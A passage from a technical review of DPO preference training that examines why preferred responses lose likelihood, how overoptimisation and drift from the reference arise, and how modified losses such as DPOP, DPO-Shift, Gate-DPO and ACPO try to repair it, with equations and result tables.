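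The comparison is good evidence that pairs interfere with each other, but weaker evidence that similarity of meaning is the reason. Preferred responses in a dataset may also share a format, a typical length or common phrases, any of which could couple their gradients. The theorem can't settle this because its update formula leaves out all effects of one response on another. A fuller first-order calculation includes them:

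$$\Delta\log\pi(y) \;\propto\; \sum_{y'} n(y')\,\big[P_{\text{true}}(y') - P_\theta(y')\big]\,\big\langle \nabla\log\pi(y),\, \nabla\log\pi(y')\big\rangle$$

Here $n(y')$ is how often $y'$ appears in the data, and the sum covers all responses to all prompts. The theorem keeps only the term where $y' = y$. With a single pair, the sum has two terms and reduces to the gradient entanglement formula.

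Razin and colleagues analyze how training on one prompt's preference pair affects the preferred response to another prompt when responses are single tokens. The pair usually makes the other prompt's preferred token less likely if it disprefers that same token, but it can also do so when the two prompts' preferences don't conflict. Suppose one prompt's preferred token is "No", and another prompt's pair prefers "Sure" to "Never". If the model currently gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Never" 0.05 as answers to the first prompt, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" for the first prompt. The strength of the effect depends on the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for every pair of prompts they checked in the Persona data. This may explain why Tajwar and colleagues found that displacement got worse with more training pairs.

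### Which explanations can hold together

The fuller formula shows how much the explanations have in common, and they conflict only if one is treated as the sole cause. The gap between the two win rates determines which responses the training pushes and in which direction. The inner products determine how far each push spreads, and CHES is an attempt to estimate them with little compute for the two responses in a pair. The squeezing effect describes how the downward push spreads among tokens that could follow the same text. Supervised fine-tuning affects the starting point by shrinking the preferred responses' gradients and leaving their likelihoods little room to rise.

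Interference between prompts can't be the sole cause, because Razin and colleagues saw the preferred response become less likely in single-token runs that each used only one pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* found no displacement with one pair in its single-step experiment, but Razin and colleagues trained for 100 steps and tried several token pairs, so the two results are compatible. Whether one pair is enough to cause displacement depends on the pair and on how far training has gone.

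IPO produces the same relation between CHES and displacement as DPO, which suggests that the shape of the DPO loss isn't responsible. For a single pair, any loss that depends only on the margin moves the model in the same direction as long as it is still widening that margin. With many pairs, the sigmoid weight changes how much each pair contributes to the total update. It could reduce displacement by giving less weight to the pairs that cause most of it, but it has no built-in tendency to do so. Pairs with similar responses may keep a high weight because their margins are hard to widen.

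An experiment could separate the remaining causes by matching pairs for length, independently varying how similar their content is and how likely the dispreferred response is at the start, and training on each group with and without prior fine-tuning. If similarity causes the fall, CHES should still predict it at equal length. If squeezing causes it, the fall should be largest where the dispreferred response was least likely at the start, and the most likely responses should become even more likely.

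Predicting which responses will become more likely is harder than predicting whether the preferred response will become less likely. For single-token responses, the gains can be predicted from the unembeddings. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the likelihood of any other response changes, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and the researchers could not determine which responses would usually benefit. CHES can therefore be used to identify preference pairs that are likely to cause displacement, but not to predict whether the lost probability will go to a paraphrase or to an answer with the opposite meaning.

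## Overoptimisation and drift from the reference policy

When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, the lost probability goes to other responses, most of which no annotator has rated. If those responses are worse, further training damages the model even though the loss keeps falling. Experiments have found this decline in quality with DPO and related losses, often before the end of the first pass through the training data.

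### How quality can fall without a reward model

Researchers first measured overoptimisation in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, then tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy. The usual explanation for a falling gold score is that the language model finds responses that are unlike the proxy's training data and that the proxy overrates.

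DPO has no separate proxy reward model and doesn't sample from the policy during training, but it still fits an implicit reward to the comparisons. The policy is always the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for that reward, so any error in the reward is also an error in the policy. Suppose training on other responses happens to raise the implicit reward of an unseen response by 0.5 relative to the rest. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of the model producing it rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. Because the response appears in no pair, the loss has no term that would correct the error.

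### Win rate and distance from the reference

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta for each loss. Every model had gone through supervised fine-tuning first, and preference training lasted one epoch. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

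With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference up to a point and then fell. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak KL constraints did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse, while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 of those steps. DPO and SLiC runs on Anthropic's dialogue data with Gemma 2 2B showed similar trends.

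This timing is evidence against the idea that the models were memorising their training pairs. During the first epoch every batch is new to the model, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new pairs. If quality falls during that epoch, lowering the expected loss no longer improves the answers. Consistent with this, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

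Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from Gao and colleagues, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. If that parabola starts from the same value, it returns to it at only four times the KL divergence at its peak. The data therefore support a rise and fall, but they don't establish how fast the gains disappear.

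IPO reached lower KL divergences than the other losses at the same beta and was less prone to overoptimisation. Part of this difference comes from how the losses use beta. In this study, IPO pulled every margin towards $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats at a beta of 0.1. At that margin, DPO's sigmoid weight is still 0.27, so DPO keeps widening the margin.

The SLiC results make it unlikely that DPO's sigmoid weight prevents overoptimisation. The version of SLiC in this study applied a hinge loss to the same margins as DPO, so a pair's weight dropped to zero as soon as its margin reached $1/\beta$. Even this didn't prevent overoptimisation, and SLiC performed much like DPO, whose weight only shrinks as the margin grows. IPO may have done better because it also pulls back margins that have gone past the target, which neither of the other losses does.

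Larger models were less prone to overoptimisation. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences, had lower win rates and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none when trained with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test still larger models, so their results don't show whether overoptimisation keeps decreasing with size.

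They also examined response length, a feature that models might exploit. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in the log-ratios of its own samples could be explained by length. Length explained more in the smaller models and in runs held closer to the reference policy. But adding a length penalty to the loss didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature involved.

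### Responses that no pair contains

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO can favour unseen responses in cases where PPO would not. Their example has three responses and one training pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second.

| | First response | Second response | Third response (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
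| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO would find | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained policies minimise the DPO loss because neither ever gives the second response. The RLHF objective rules out the third response because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference never gives. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could find by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss could not be found by PPO in this way.

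The proof that the reverse is false relies on the zero in the reference policy. Real language models give every response some probability. If the reference gave the third response a probability of one in a million, the DPO policy in the table would also be the RLHF optimum for some reward. At a beta of 0.1, that reward would be only about 1.5 higher for the third response than for the first, and very low for the second. A faulty reward model could assign such rewards, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO can exploit such faults. PPO's practical advantage is that it learns from its own samples and applies the KL penalty to them. It would rarely sample a one-in-a-million response, and if the response became common, the penalty would apply to it.

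DPO and PPO differed as expected in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the marked unseen responses at low probabilities and learned the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues studied how preference training moves probability in a toy problem with 27 possible sequences of three actions. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three sequences and then trained it on one preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair. That probability concentrated on a few sequences, so drift in this experiment also narrowed the policy. DPO's results varied considerably between repeated runs, as one would expect when many policies minimise the same loss.

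They suggest why a small beta might make this worse. One can treat DPO as learning a value for each partial response, which depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never appear there in the data. As beta shrinks, this value approaches that of the single best continuation, so one overrated token can raise the value of every partial response leading up to it. This reading of the loss is mathematically valid, but the trends in the toy problem were similar at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which offers little support for the predicted effect of beta.

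### What the data would have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask what a dataset must contain for DPO to be reliable. They assume that the reference policy generated the responses, and they define *global coverage* as the existence of a constant $C$ such that, for every policy that training could produce and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

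If this holds, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. If it fails, a policy can have a small error on those responses and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

$C$ is again infinite because a response has a reference probability of zero, but a finite $C$ can also make the guarantee worthless. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 under the reference has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If training could produce a policy that always gives this response, $C$ would be at least 10³⁰.

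RLHF needs only *local coverage*, meaning that the ratio of policy to reference probabilities is bounded for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues show that RLHF stays within such a KL divergence if the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on the KL-penalised objective, so its gain in expected reward must be at least as large as its KL penalty. This gain is at most $2R$, so the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, or 20 nats when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO has no such limit because its loss includes no penalty on the policy's own output.

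The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a KL divergence of 20 nats still allows a lot of drift and the argument assumes that reinforcement learning finds the optimum. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a small KL divergence can still make a particular response exponentially more likely than the reference does, so the local constant may be finite but very large.

HyPO, a method built to test this idea, adds the missing penalty to DPO. It samples responses from the current policy during training to estimate the KL divergence. The samples need no labels, so the preference data stay the same. The table gives results on Reddit summaries, averaged over three random seeds.

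| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO drifted less than DPO and produced better summaries, which is good evidence that the movement outside the training pairs was harmful. The comparison would be more convincing with several betas, because a larger beta might also have limited DPO's drift. HyPO's drift was still large. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 49 nats is about 0.9 nats per token, compared with 1.3 for DPO. HyPO's win rates were also below those of PPO in comparable work, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage isn't the whole explanation.

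### Why a KL penalty is too weak for fixed data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is a poor measure of how far a policy can safely move when the data are fixed. Let $e(y)$ be the error of the learned reward on a response. Training on the reference policy's responses keeps this error small on average under the reference, but the trained policy's quality depends on the error on its own responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects the two:

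$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,|e(y)|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $C^\pi$ measures how well the reference policy's responses cover the policy $\pi$. It equals 1 plus twice the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ under the reference. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$, whereas $C^\pi$ averages the ratio itself, so it is far more sensitive to responses that were rare under the reference and have become common.

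For example, suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales everything else down slightly. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but $C^\pi$ is about 101. If the learned reward is off by 10 on this response and correct everywhere else, its root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.01, while its average error under the trained policy is 0.1. The KL penalty for this change would be very small, even though the error becomes ten times as large.

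Huang and colleagues therefore also penalise the chi-squared divergence. Repeating the derivation of DPO with both penalties gives a loss they call χPO, in which each log-ratio $h$ becomes $h + e^h$, the log-ratio plus the ratio. They clip the difference between the two responses' values of this sum, since the ratio can become huge for long texts. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can make a response at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, compared with about $e^{R/\beta}$ times under the KL penalty alone. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

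The χPO loss also distinguishes between policies that have the same DPO loss. In the earlier example, two policies had the same margin of 4.6 nats, but one had doubled the preferred response's probability and the other had cut it to a third. χPO replaces the margin with a quantity that is 6.6 for the first policy and 4.9 for the second, so its loss is lower for the first policy, which has no displacement.

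The main theorem bounds the difference in average true reward $J$ between the trained policy $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi^*$. For $n$ training pairs and a suitable beta, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $V$ limits how far apart the implicit rewards of two responses can be. The bound implies that, with enough data, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, including the reference itself, whose coefficient is 1. Comparable bounds for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy in the set, so they are useless if the data cover even one policy badly.

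The theorem applies when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy generates the data, the set of policies includes the optimal one, and training finds the best fit. The best beta depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which a developer doesn't know, but a fixed beta still gives a bound, though a somewhat weaker one. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5, so the theorem is more useful for comparing penalties than for predicting the quality of a particular model.

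Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has a safe response and two rare ones. The safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. With 1,000 training pairs, each rare response has a reference probability of 1 in 2,000. One rare response has a reward of 1, while the other and all remaining responses have a reward of 0. The chance that neither rare response appears in the data is about 14%, and training may then identify the wrong one as the best. The table gives the resulting policies, calculated from Huang and colleagues' formulas.

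| Beta | DPO: safe response | DPO: wrong rare response | χPO: safe response | χPO: wrong rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 86% | 0.2% |

At a small beta, DPO puts nearly all its probability on a response that is absent from the training data, while χPO keeps most of its probability on the safe response. DPO does almost as well as χPO once beta is large enough, so careful tuning avoids most of the failure in this problem. Huang and colleagues need a more complicated construction to show that DPO can fail at every beta.

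### How strongly to hold to the reference

A large beta limits improvement as well as drift. Liu, Liu and Cohan point out that the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which preference training is supposed to surpass, so penalising every departure from it can limit performance. Beta can also be too small, as their degenerate Tulu 2 model showed. They also found that the strength of the constraint can change how methods rank. At its best setting, DPO outperformed ORPO, which has no reference policy, reversing the ranking reported in earlier work.

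The beta that scores best on one benchmark can still worsen performance on other tasks. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on tasks unrelated to the preferences in that dataset.

| Test | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate) | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
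| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.9% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.8% | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% |

The changes in mathematics, HellaSwag and MMLU are small. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so DPO's drop there is roughly 17 answers. The drop on MT-Bench is more notable because it came with a gain on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer who checked only AlpacaEval 2 would have missed it. HyPO's explicit penalty avoided nearly all of that drop. The experiment probably understates the risk to other skills, because Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers.

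Some methods also move the reference during training. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe these methods as a response to the decline in quality when a policy moves far from a fixed reference. Moving the reference keeps the policy's measured distance from it small, but the policy can still drift further from the original model.

### New samples and repeated rounds

If the trouble comes from responses outside the data, collecting labels for the model's current responses should help. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions and used a separate model to measure the share of safe answers.

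DPO on the existing pairs raised the share of safe answers from 42% to 55%. Fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset before DPO raised it to 72%, which suggests that the mismatch between the model and its training pairs was part of the problem. Further rounds of DPO used new responses generated by the fine-tuned model and labelled by a learned reward model, and each round took the latest model as its reference. The share reached 87% after one of these rounds and 99.7% after two, about the same as with PPO.

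Helpfulness, however, was lower with the new samples. It scored −1.6 (higher is better) after DPO on the existing pairs with the extra fine-tuning, and between −3.3 and −3.0 in the four rounds with new samples. PPO scored 1.7 from the original starting point and 4.5 with the extra fine-tuning. A model can become safer by giving less useful answers, so the safety figures alone overstate the benefit of new samples. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where a single reward measured quality, new samples raised DPO's score from 0.61 to 0.68, and PPO reached 0.72.

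DPO did worst on programming. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on correct and incorrect solutions from CodeContest, a set of competition problems. After one epoch, the DPO model solved none of the test problems and often produced meaningless code. The supervised model had solved 15%, and PPO reached 22%. The large DPO model degenerated even with both the sigmoid weight and the reference policy in place.

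Training on the model's own programs helped only a little. Iterative DPO solved 3% of the CodeContest problems, far below the supervised model. On APPS, another programming benchmark, it solved 34% of introductory problems, compared with 39% for the supervised model and 44% for PPO. In the APPS runs, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset whenever the model had produced no correct one, so these runs were not fully on-policy.

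PPO's results also depended on tuning. With a small batch size and without the study's improvements, the PPO-trained model solved only 18% of the introductory problems, so reinforcement learning can damage a model as well. Because the comparison relies on well-tuned PPO, it doesn't show that switching from DPO to PPO is enough.

Repeated rounds also weaken the constraint on drift if each one starts from a new reference. Suppose the labels always reflect the same reward $r$ and every round reaches its optimum. Each round then multiplies the policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds

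$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each of $k$ rounds gives the same optimum as a single round with beta divided by $k$. Four rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore give the same policy as one round at 0.025. For two equally likely responses with an 80% majority for the first, the odds are about a million to one after the first round and about 10²⁴ to one after the fourth. New samples provide information about the responses the model now gives, but resetting the reference makes the final policy more concentrated. If the labels come from a learned reward model, its errors also build up from round to round. Keeping the original reference, or raising beta with each round, would avoid this compounding.

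### Displacement and overoptimisation

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the log probability of held-out preferred responses. As with KL divergence, models improved at first as these responses became less likely, but got worse as the probability fell further. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models.

The two curves resemble each other because displacement, after fine-tuning on the preferred responses, is roughly a KL divergence between the reference and the trained policy. It takes less computation than the usual KL divergence because it requires no new samples, but the plots don't show that it provides any extra information about quality. Showing that displacement predicts overoptimisation would require comparing runs with the same KL divergence but different amounts of displacement.

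Theory gives a reason to expect both good and bad outcomes from the same fall in likelihood. Song and colleagues describe a model that extends a trend from the training responses to unseen ones. The rewards in their printed example favour a response in the data, contrary to the accompanying text, but the idea is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a model can write a summary of 20, 40 or 60 words and initially chooses each a third of the time. Annotators compare only the two shorter ones, and 80% prefer 40 words to 20. If the model's implicit reward can only rise or fall in a straight line with length, the DPO optimum at a beta of 1 multiplies the odds by 4 at each step:

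| | 20 words | 40 words (preferred) | 60 words (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After DPO | 5% | 19% | 76% |

The preferred summary has become much less likely even though the model fits the annotators' choices perfectly. The model has improved if readers like 60-word summaries even better, but it has overoptimised if they find them tedious. The training pairs and the fall in likelihood are the same in both cases.

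Song and colleagues tested DPO in two simulations. In the first, the true reward depended on 16 features that all responses shared, and the data covered 50 of 100 responses. DPO made the preferred responses less likely and correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the second, the responses shared no features, so the data contained no information about the unseen half. DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, regardless of how good they were.

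The example from Huang and colleagues fits this account. At a beta of 0.05, DPO cut the probability of the safe response from 50% to 4%, which is displacement, and moved most of that probability to a worthless response, which is overoptimisation. Both resulted from a wrong guess about a response outside the data. If the guess had been correct, the same displacement would have raised the reward to nearly twice that of the safe response. On current evidence, displacement accompanies overoptimisation but doesn't reliably predict it, so a developer has to judge new samples from the model to know whether probability has moved to better or worse responses.

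## Modified losses and data selection, and what they repair

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely, and a few to keep answers varied. Each change also tests an explanation. If the push against the dispreferred response causes the drop, weakening that push should reduce it. If pairs of similar responses cause it, removing them should help without any change to the loss. If the drop in likelihood itself harms the model, preventing it should produce better answers.

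### Changing the balance between the two pushes

A DPO step pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with equal strength. Several repairs make the strengths unequal, so that the step is proportional to $a\,g_w - b\,g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log probabilities. The preferred response then becomes more likely if

$$a\,\|g_w\|^2 > b\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

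In the earlier example, the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses have lengths 1 and 1.5 and an inner product of 1.2. DPO sets $a = b$, which makes the preferred response less likely because its squared gradient length, 1, is less than the inner product. Any ratio $a/b$ above 1.2 makes it more likely instead.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), the loss proposed in *Smaug*, raises $a$ when the preferred response has fallen below its reference likelihood. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

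$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-h_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

While $h_\theta(y_w)$ is negative, $a$ is $1+\lambda$ and $b$ is 1. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 is enough to make the preferred response rise, and a $\lambda$ of 1 makes both responses rise. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the margin shrinks until the preferred response returns to its reference likelihood. The penalty then switches off, so DPOP sets a soft floor at the reference likelihood but does nothing to raise preferred responses above it.

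A simpler repair adds a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. As the margin grows, the sigmoid weight shrinks the DPO gradient but not the gradient of this term. With a beta of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.02, the term adds 40% to the push on the preferred response at the start of training. Once the sigmoid weight has fallen to 0.12, it adds about 170%, so late in training the loss acts mostly like supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues extend their theory to such losses and show how the term counteracts displacement. Their refusal experiments, described below, show its limits.

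DPO-Shift lowers $b$ instead. Yang and colleagues multiply the dispreferred response's log-ratio by a coefficient $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - f\,\beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Unlike the DPO loss, the modified loss rises when both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. If both lose 20 nats, an $f$ of 0.5 raises the loss as much as losing 10 nats of margin would. An $f$ of 0.95 raises it only as much as losing 1 nat would.

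Yang and colleagues prove that the mean log probability of preferred responses after one DPO-Shift step differs from its value after one DPO step by $1-f$ times an average whose terms have the sign of $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. They found this inner product to be positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, using a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, so the repair should usually work. For the remaining pairs, weakening the push on the dispreferred response makes the preferred one less likely than it would be under DPO.

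By the same theorem, however, lowering $f$ makes the margin grow more slowly. A lower $f$ reduced a smoothed measure of correct ranking for 81.7% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, either constant or varied linearly during training. They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with a range of coefficients and report that DPO-Shift largely removed displacement and did better than DPO on MT-Bench and in a win-rate test they designed.

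In the example above, the preferred response becomes more likely only if the coefficient $f$ is below 0.83. At 0.95, the response's likelihood still falls, though about 30% more slowly than under DPO. Whether a mild coefficient is enough therefore depends on how closely the gradients align, which may explain why other teams got such different results from the method.

### Weakening the push on responses that are already unlikely

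The squeezing effect suggests a more selective repair. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves most of the probability to the model's most likely outputs, so the push on the dispreferred response should do little harm until that response becomes rare. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, replace DPO-Shift's constant with a gate computed separately for each pair:

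$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(y_w) - g\,h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,[s - \tau]\big)$$

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.10. The gate is 0.99 when this mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. In the other version, $s$ is the 10th percentile of the dispreferred response's token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the model isn't trained to lower the loss by changing the gate.

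The gate also keeps the sigmoid weight high. Suppose the preferred response is at its reference likelihood and the dispreferred one has fallen 30 nats below its own. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's weight is 0.05. A gate of 0.1 raises it to 0.43, so the push on the preferred response is about nine times as strong. DPO's sigmoid weight weakens the pushes on both responses together, whereas the gate mainly weakens the downward push on the dispreferred response, which squeezing makes dangerous.

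Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives changes, in nats, relative to the model before preference training. "Unrelated" refers to a fixed set of other responses.

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
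| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses and greatly reduced the fall for other responses. But its margin was much smaller than DPO's, so part of the improvement may come from changing the model less. A DPO run stopped at a margin of 8.5 would make a fairer comparison. The IPO row partly makes up for the lack of one, because IPO reached the same margin as one version of Gate-DPO but reduced the likelihood of unrelated responses five times as much.

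Cal-DPO also made preferred responses more likely, without any gate. It adds a term that draws implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Weakening the training signal for unlikely responses can therefore prevent displacement, but it isn't necessary.

The geometric-mean gate can shrink to 0.007, which nearly removes the dispreferred response's contribution, whereas the other gate never falls below 0.44. Both led to about the same change in preferred responses. Halving the contribution at the right time seems to have been enough, although DPO-Shift's constant reduction made little difference in the same setting.

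Ren and Sutherland proposed extended fine-tuning, which trains on both responses of each pair before DPO and so makes the dispreferred one more likely. If squeezing causes displacement, this should reduce it. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses still fell by 12.2 nats, about as much as without the extra training. However, the extra training also raises the preferred responses' starting likelihood, so they have further to fall, which may hide a benefit.

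Mouiche and Bahi also trained three other models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and used UltraFeedback as a second dataset. Preferred responses gained likelihood under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of model and dataset. In some combinations, Gate-DPO had little to repair. With LLaMA-7B on the dialogue data, DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 0.06 nats and that of dispreferred ones by 0.9, so it had barely changed the model.

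The evidence that gating improves answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, in 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. The gated model won 52% to 69% of the time. A win rate from 30 prompts has a standard error of about 9 points if each prompt counts once. The 32 comparisons also reuse the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent comparisons would be.

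### A coefficient that depends on the margin

In *ACPO*, Huang and colleagues also scale down the dispreferred response, but their coefficient depends on the margin and the length of the responses. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the two responses, which already include beta. The coefficient is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}, \qquad \tau = 0.1\,\big(|y_w| + |y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In their main experiments, they clip $\hat\alpha$ to lie between 0.3 and 0.95 and compute it once per batch. When the preferred response has a reward of 2, the dispreferred one a reward of −25 and the target is 20, the coefficient is 0.72, which makes the effective margin exactly 20. The aim is to stop pushing the dispreferred response down once the pair has reached its target.

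The rule can rarely matter for long responses, because training on a pair has almost stopped by the time it reaches that target. Two 100-token responses have a target of 20, and at an effective margin of 20 the sigmoid weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Until then, if the dispreferred response is below its reference likelihood, the coefficient stays at its ceiling of 0.95, the same constant that Huang and colleagues used for DPO-Shift. The rule has more effect on short answers. Two five-token answers have a target of 1, where the weight is still 0.27.

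The coefficient also falls when the dispreferred response is above its reference likelihood and the preferred one is below the target. The ratio is then negative, and clipping sets the coefficient to 0.3, so the push is weakest before the dispreferred response has lost any likelihood. Huang and colleagues set this case aside in their analysis, but it could explain some of the difference between ACPO and DPO-Shift.

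On InternVL3-14B, the reward of preferred responses ended near +10 with ACPO, compared with +2 with DPO. The two methods had similar margins. The table gives scores on POPE, which tests for hallucinated objects.

| | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

ACPO avoided DPO's drop in score on this test, though it scored less than a point above the untrained models. A constant coefficient achieved nearly the same result for the larger model but made no difference for the smaller one.

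ACPO also improved instruction following more than DPO did, scoring 0.57 against 0.50 for the larger model and 0.53 against 0.49 for the smaller one. These results support weakening the push on dispreferred responses. They don't show that preventing displacement reduced hallucination, because preferred responses stayed above their reference likelihood even under DPO. Huang and colleagues used private preference data, so the result is hard for others to check.

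### Repairs that move the model less

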